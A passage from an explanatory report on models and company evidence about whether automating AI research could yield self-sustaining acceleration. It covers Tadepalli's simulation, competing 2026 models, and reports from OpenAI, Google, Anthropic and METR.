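| Time horizon growth per year | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | 0% |

The efficiency return exceeds one in 56% of draws (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52), and the capability return exceeds one in 85% (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22). Both exceed one in 49% of draws, only the capability return in 37%, only the efficiency return in 7%, and neither in 7%.

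The efficiency return is lower than the capability return in 80% of draws, and Tadepalli considers this figure more reliable than the 49%. But the capability return has less margin than its central value of 3.45 suggests. Its median in the simulation is only 2.01, mainly because the ranges for k and σ extend much further below their central values than above them.

Tadepalli suggests that a government wanting to prevent an explosion could restrict efficiency progress, because in the model an r_E of one or less prevents one however fast capability improves. The central estimate implies a cut of about 6%, but given the interval around it, the necessary cut could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

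### Why efficiency growth dominates

The shares in the last column are first-order Sobol indices, a standard way to divide up uncertainty. Each draw gets a score of 1 if there is an explosion and 0 if not. Explosions occur in 49% of draws, so the variance of the score is 0.49 × 0.51, or about 0.25. An input's index is the proportion by which this variance would fall, on average, if we learned its true value.

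Efficiency growth has a high index because explosions are concentrated in the draws where it is fast. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth are explosions, so no uncertainty remains there. Among the fastest fifth, 85% are explosions, and the variance falls to about 0.13. Averaged over all rates, learning efficiency growth would reduce the variance by 45%. Learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from combinations of efficiency growth with the other inputs. For example, a rate of 1.0 is enough for an explosion if research staff grow at 0.8 a year but too slow if they grow at 1.1.

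The figures of 0% and 85% follow almost directly from the range Tadepalli chose for staff growth, which is 0.64 to 1.15. In the slowest fifth, efficiency growth is below about 0.66 a year, so r_E has almost no chance of exceeding one. In the fastest fifth, efficiency growth is at least about 1.29, which is above the highest staff growth, so r_E always exceeds one and every failure is due to capability.

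The 11% index therefore understates how much staff growth matters. Holding staff growth at 0.64 and changing nothing else gives explosions in about 78% of draws, while holding it at 1.15 gives about 21%. The index is low only because Tadepalli gave staff growth a narrow range, and neither end of that range reflects measurement error in staff numbers.

### Moving the central estimate

The next table shows the model's results recalculated with different central rates of efficiency growth, keeping Tadepalli's spread and all the other inputs the same. The shares are approximate.

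| Central estimate of efficiency growth | Rate per year | Share of explosions |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models retrained | 0.45 | 6% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, retraining with extrapolation | 0.74 | 32% |
| Tadepalli's pool | 0.92 | 49% |
| The same pool without its lowest estimate | 1.08 | 61% |
| *The Price of Progress*, running costs | 1.17 | 66% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, benchmark index | 1.77 | 82% |
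| Ho's judgement in early 2026 | 2.30 | 85% |

Depending on which of these estimates a reader trusts, the likely outcome ranges from a fizzle to an explosion. Removing the lowest estimate from Tadepalli's pool moves the result by 12 percentage points, even though that estimate has a weight of only one sixth.

The share levels off at about 85% because capability then becomes the constraint. Efficiency growth is therefore the most valuable thing to measure only when the central r_E is close to one. If Ho's best guess were right and the spread no wider, efficiency would pass in nearly every draw, and learning its exact rate would resolve very little. Researchers would then do better to study which tasks AI can't do. But nobody knows yet whether Ho's guess is right, so efficiency growth is still worth measuring.

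Tadepalli also draws the inputs independently, apart from using the same staff growth in both returns, reasoning that they come from unrelated sources. But software's share of horizon growth, s, is calculated from efficiency growth. The formula divides one estimate of that growth, 1.27 a year, by the sum of that rate and the growth of training compute. With the pooled rate of 0.92 instead, s would be 0.38 rather than 0.46, and the central capability return would be about 2.9. Slow efficiency growth would therefore lower both returns. This link probably changes the 49% very little, since the efficiency return already falls short in most of the slow cases, but it means the capability estimate isn't separate evidence.

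### How solid is the capability return?

Tadepalli's central value of k, 1.31, is based on only 15 of the 96 timed tasks, those that took longer than four hours. Including tasks longer than two hours lowers k to 0.73, and including those longer than one hour lowers it to 0.52. No one has estimated σ directly, and Tadepalli takes 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of the whole economy. Either k = 0.52 or σ = 0 would lower the central r_C to about 1.4, which is still high enough for runaway progress, but both together would lower it to about 0.5.

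The longest task with a measured time took people 18.5 hours, so applying the same distribution to projects lasting weeks or months is an extrapolation. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring, a clearly defined scope and little outside context. Much research has none of these features, and AI may learn to do that research last. Chan and colleagues report that there are no empirical data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they would slow progress.

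Ord also objects more deeply to using time horizons to measure general ability. They are somewhat like a machine's mean time between failures, which goes to infinity when the machine stops making mistakes. An AI with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer work in METR's tests, but it could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. In Tadepalli's model, an infinite horizon means that AI can do every research task, so if Ord is right, the model's capability return is too high.

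### Constant elasticities and missing inputs

Tadepalli assumes that η and μ stay the same at every level of technology, so a 1% advance always brings the same percentage gain in efficiency and the same percentage fall in human-only work. This assumption extends from today's systems to ones millions of times more efficient, but the historical data cover only the beginning of that range.

Cunningham and colleagues describe how such a relationship could break down. Suppose AI can improve one part of the training process but not another, and the total compute required is the sum of what the two parts use. Improving the first part saves a lot of compute while that part accounts for most of the total. Once it accounts for little, further improvement hardly changes the total. The result is a growth spurt that looks self-sustaining until the other part becomes the bottleneck. Some improvements also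 have low limits. If the low-level programs that run on the chips already achieve 50% of the possible speed, better code can at most double it.

The model counts only the computing power that runs automated researchers. It leaves out experiment compute. Counting that as a research input, as Ho and Whitfill do, would raise input growth from 0.86 to 1.15 and lower the central efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.80. Holding experiment compute fixed would lower the return further. The model also leaves out training compute, except in the adjustment to horizon growth. In an appendix, Cunningham's group gives an extreme example of why that could matter. Suppose capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms then help only until A reaches T, so on fixed hardware progress would stop there, however many automated researchers a company had.

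Chan's group adds data to the list of possible bottlenecks. After 2028, internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems more capable than they are. Models can generate their own training material in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. It is unclear how far that method extends to fields such as biology, where feedback is slow and expensive.

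Other omissions make an explosion look less likely than it is. If AI became much better than any person at choosing research directions, Tadepalli's model would count this only as an efficiency gain on that one task. Such superhuman judgement is often central to forecasts of very fast progress. The model also doesn't cover what would happen after full automation, which some experts expect within a few years.

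For these reasons, Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion. The figure is the share of draws that produce one, using ranges chosen to span the published evidence and a model that omits several constraints. Nobody has quantified most of those constraints, so there is no good way to correct the figure, and even the direction of the correction is uncertain.

### Other models from 2026

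Cunningham's group reaches a more negative verdict with a model that depends just as heavily on efficiency growth. They multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates if the product is above one. One is the ratio of efficiency growth to research input growth, which they set at one. Another is the effect of efficiency on capability, which they estimate at 6.5 using Epoch AI's capability index. What remains is how much an extra point on the index adds to research effort. To reach the threshold, each point has to add at least

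1 / (6.5 × g_A/g_E)

or about 15%. For comparison, they take the 16-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8 and a fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported. That comes to about 9% a point, and they consider even this too generous.

The same paper lists Ho's estimate of tenfold efficiency growth but doesn't use it in the calculation. With tenfold growth and research input still tripling each year, the requirement falls to about 7% a point, so 9% would be enough. The conclusion changes once efficiency growth passes about sevenfold a year, a rate well within the range of published estimates.

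The two papers disagree about whether the efficiency of running AI is essential, partly because they define capability differently. In an appendix, Cunningham and coauthors treat efficiency as a separate area of research with its own feedback loop. They add that loop's strength to the main loop's, so each can make up for weakness in the other. This is possible because, in their model, a more capable system also gets more research done on the same chips. Tadepalli counts capability only as a wider range of tasks, so the workforce doesn't grow without efficiency gains.

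METR has some evidence on how strong the extra loop is. It paid for AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off at a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding improvements at higher spending. If this is typical, running more automated researchers currently adds little once the easy improvements are gone.

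Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a wider feedback loop that includes other fields of research and the investment that economic growth pays for. Growth becomes explosive when these effects together outweigh diminishing returns, so slow software progress alone doesn't rule it out. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere produces a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result if task automation advances fast enough. The result doesn't contradict Tadepalli's 49%, which was estimated with hardware held fixed, because their model lets hardware and investment grow.

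Ord's model is the exception, because its threshold depends on how quickly the feedback loop gets shorter and on what happens at levels of technology that nobody has observed, rather than on measured efficiency growth. Slow progress now could be followed by much faster progress, or fast progress by much slower. Ord accepts that a measured return above one is some evidence for an explosion and a return below one is some evidence against it, but argues that neither can settle the question without strong assumptions about the shape of the whole curve.

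Tadepalli makes such an assumption by using power laws throughout. In that model, any lasting acceleration also reaches infinity in finite time. But in one of Ord's examples, where the level of technology, A, grows at the rate A log A, the percentage growth rate rises forever while A stays finite at every date. Tadepalli's definition of an explosion would exclude this case, because each further 1% of progress raises the growth rate by an ever smaller percentage.

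## Do AI companies' reports of faster research show that r is above one?

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published figures from their own research teams, and some of these figures suggest that AI has already sped up AI research. But research can speed up at any value of r, because the speed-up may only reflect an increase in research input.

An outsider who sees only an initial jump in the rate of efficiency growth can't tell whether r is above one. Suppose AI assistance makes a company's research input four times as large overnight, input then stays constant, and λ is 0.5. Efficiency at first grows twice as fast as before, whatever the value of β. If β is 1, r is 0.5, and growth is back to its old rate by the time efficiency has doubled. If β is 0.25, r is 2, and after the same doubling the growth rate is still 1.7 times the old one.

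### The ratio during a surge of AI labour

To get r from a company's records, an analyst needs the growth of total research input, including AI labour, and the efficiency growth that resulted. Ho and Whitfill's OpenAI figures are 1.15 a year for input and 1.1 for efficiency, which give 0.96. Now suppose AI labour adds 0.69 a year to input growth, enough to double research input annually by itself. (With a weight of one third on labour, each employee would have to get about eight times as much done after a year.) If efficiency growth stays at 1.1, the simple ratio is

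1.1 / (1.15 + 0.69) ≈ 0.60

AI help with research lowers the estimate of r unless efficiency also grows faster. Efficiency would have to grow 6.3-fold a year, instead of threefold, for the estimate to reach one.

But 0.60 would also be wrong, because the ratio equals r only when growth is steady, and efficiency growth takes time to respond to faster input growth. The table applies the law of motion to two kinds of change, with β at 1 and the true r at 0.96 in both. In the first, AI labour raises input growth to 1.84 a year and keeps it there. In the second, new tools slightly more than double research input in a single step, which doubles the pace of efficiency growth, and input then goes back to growing at 1.15 a year.

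| Time since the change | Ratio after a lasting rise in input growth | Ratio after a one-off jump in input |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 0.60 | 1.91 |
| 6 months | 0.77 | 1.34 |
| 1 year | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| 2 years | 0.94 | 1.01 |

An analyst could therefore report a fizzle or an explosion from the same underlying r. The errors last longer when β is smaller. If β is 0.3, the two ratios after a year are 0.71 and 1.49. The errors can be corrected, but only with β and the rate at which efficiency growth is changing, and no company has published either.

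Ho and Whitfill also describe an alternative equation from the economist Phil Trammell, in which the existing level of software limits how much a sudden, large increase in research effort can achieve. If this equation is more accurate, a small speed-up today would be weak evidence about long-run returns. They add that it is harder to estimate than the standard equation.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, mostly measures input. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of an AI agent's running time, for every human workday. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

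Converting those hours into research input requires knowing how much an agent's hour is worth relative to a person's. Suppose agents and people worked equal hours on 1 June. If an agent's hour is worth as much as a person's, labour per employee doubled in two and a half months, which adds about 1.1 a year to input growth when labour has a weight of one third. If an agent's hour is worth a tenth as much, it adds about 0.3. With efficiency growth still at 1.1, the simple ratio is 0.48 in the first case and 0.77 in the second. The true relative value is unknown and probably changes with every new model. People still had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

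In August, OpenAI's researchers also ran a record number of experiments per person. The company notes that its available computing power had also grown a lot, and it expects overall progress to lag behind such measures. In a second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026), OpenAI lists experiments under "Outputs", alongside lines of code changed and a capability index. Experiments fit better as an input, which is how Erdil and colleagues treated the tests run on Stockfish. Of the three, only the index measures what the research achieved, and it can also rise because a company trains on more chips.

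*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of training-run checks but failed 75% of complex tasks that involved writing inference code, the code that runs finished models. These success rates don't measure total input or output, but they help in judging how useful an hour of an agent's work is. The failures on inference code matter more than most, because better inference code is one way to run more agents on the same chips.

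Benchmarks are a poor substitute for these internal figures. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that benchmark trends imply AI can do tasks 33 times as long as those the same models can do in real work at OpenAI, both at 80% reliability. The ratio for Google was 41. An analyst who valued AI labour by its benchmark scores could greatly overstate research input.

Google looked for a change in output, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI has automated some parts of the work. By then Google was using AI to some degree in almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas, according to a company statement quoted by Chan and colleagues.

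A lab can use AI heavily and still make progress at only a steady pace. If ideas are getting harder to find, the lab needs more research input each year just to keep that pace, and AI may be supplying it. A steady pace would not show that r is below one, because r also depends on how fast research input is growing, and Google has not published that figure.

### Anthropic and METR's assessment

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, is mainly about how much work each person gets done. Engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, which the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research employees, the median respondent estimated producing four times as much with the best available model as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

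A fourfold gain in labour speeds up progress by much less than fourfold. With a weight of one third on labour, it raises research input by 59%. The pace of progress then rises by 59% if λ is one and by about 32% if λ is 0.6. Even these estimates may be too high, because the Cobb-Douglas formula behind them lets labour substitute for other inputs fairly easily. Anthropic has already found that people can't review code as fast as AI writes it, and that its staff have far more new ideas than they can pursue.

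One of Anthropic's tests measures how good AI is at one kind of research task, though its results look like efficiency gains. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The size of the speed-up depends on how wasteful the starting program was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a gain in real training.

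According to a later Anthropic figure, which Chan and colleagues cite, the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This figure describes who does the work, so total input could have risen a little or a great deal over the same months.

The best evidence on output comes from outside the company. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), staff of the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimate that Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9,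 and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration, and tentatively credits AI with about 80% of it. If that is right, a feedback loop is operating, but the estimate doesn't show whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself.

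Converting growth in the index into growth in efficiency magnifies the uncertainty. In the benchmark formula from earlier, capability rises in proportion to the growth of training compute plus the growth of efficiency. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year throughout and efficiency used to grow threefold. If the index now rises 1.4 times as fast as before, the formula implies that efficiency is growing about 8-fold a year. If it rises twice as fast, efficiency is growing 36-fold. METR's full range of 1.1 to 2.9 implies anything from about 4-fold to more than 300-fold. Rates near the top of that range are hard to believe, so the formula may not hold for the newest models, or some of the extra capability may have come from something other than efficiency.

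Estimating r from even a reliable figure would also require the growth rate of inputs. If a company is in the middle of a sudden change, the ratio of the figure to that rate can be far above or below r.

Some of the new AI labour also comes from running agents on more chips. Any part of the acceleration that depends on giving agents a larger share of a growing chip supply would not continue if the hardware were fixed.

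People disagree about how much AI had contributed before the summer. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought AI made researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain the jump in capability that came with Claude Mythos. METR likewise thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it compounds depends on diminishing returns. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that there are no observed bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. This is the most direct support for a high r in any of these reports, since weak diminishing returns mean a low β. Outsiders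 can't check it, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### The missing figures

Cunningham and colleagues list three things companies could measure and share: how fast efficiency is growing inside the company, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The first is the numerator of r. The second gives the weights for the denominator, and the third would help determine how many hours of human work equal one hour of an agent's work.

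One year of such data would give only another ratio. To separate λ from β, a company would have to report efficiency and input at several dates, preferably covering periods when input grew at different speeds. The recent surge in AI labour could help, because the two exponents are hardest to separate when efficiency and input rise smoothly together.

AI companies could track their efficiency against a fixed level of performance. Cunningham's team notes that the training time needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. A company could repeat this measurement every few months with a more recent model as the target, and publish the results without describing the methods behind the gains. Chan's group wants governments to consider requiring standard reports of this kind, including efficiency gains and how companies divide their research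 spending. Anthropic said it made its redactions because the information could help other developers, and the same objection might apply to some of these figures.

### Randomly assigned compute

Ho and Whitfill argue that analysts have already learned most of what they can from historical records and should turn to experiments. One proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much software progress each group makes. Random assignment would separate the effect of computing from the quality of the ideas. Companies presumably give more chips to projects that look promising, so simply comparing well-equipped and poorly equipped teams would attribute to the chips some progress that came from better ideas.

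Such a trial would show how much scarce compute slows research, and therefore whether r needs the threefold cut described earlier. It would not measure β, because all the teams start from the same software. To measure β, an experimenter could start teams from the software of different years and compare how much work the next improvement takes. AI agents would be cheap subjects, but their training data includes the later discoveries.

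OpenAI came close to running a trial by accident in 2026. After security restrictions on August 7, the chips allocated to training experiments on its Astra models fell by 59% within a week. Researchers moved most of that capacity to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. A real trial would have to stop participants from replacing the lost compute this way.

Ho and Whitfill also suggest controlled tests of how much software progress comes from better data. They think a large share would make an explosion less likely. Patel and Han ran a test of this kind by training small models with old recipes and datasets. A third proposal is to test how well methods that work in small training runs work in large ones. If most work in both, researchers could find improvements without many large experiments.

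The last proposal is the hardest to carry out, because testing a method at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading AI model, which very few organisations have. Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle the matter, partly because analysts would still have to interpret the results with a model that may be wrong. One reader of the proposal doubted that it would produce much that machine learning research doesn't already contain. The reader would rather study what stops AI from doing the research itself, such as its need for large amounts of data and its difficulty learning continually on the job.
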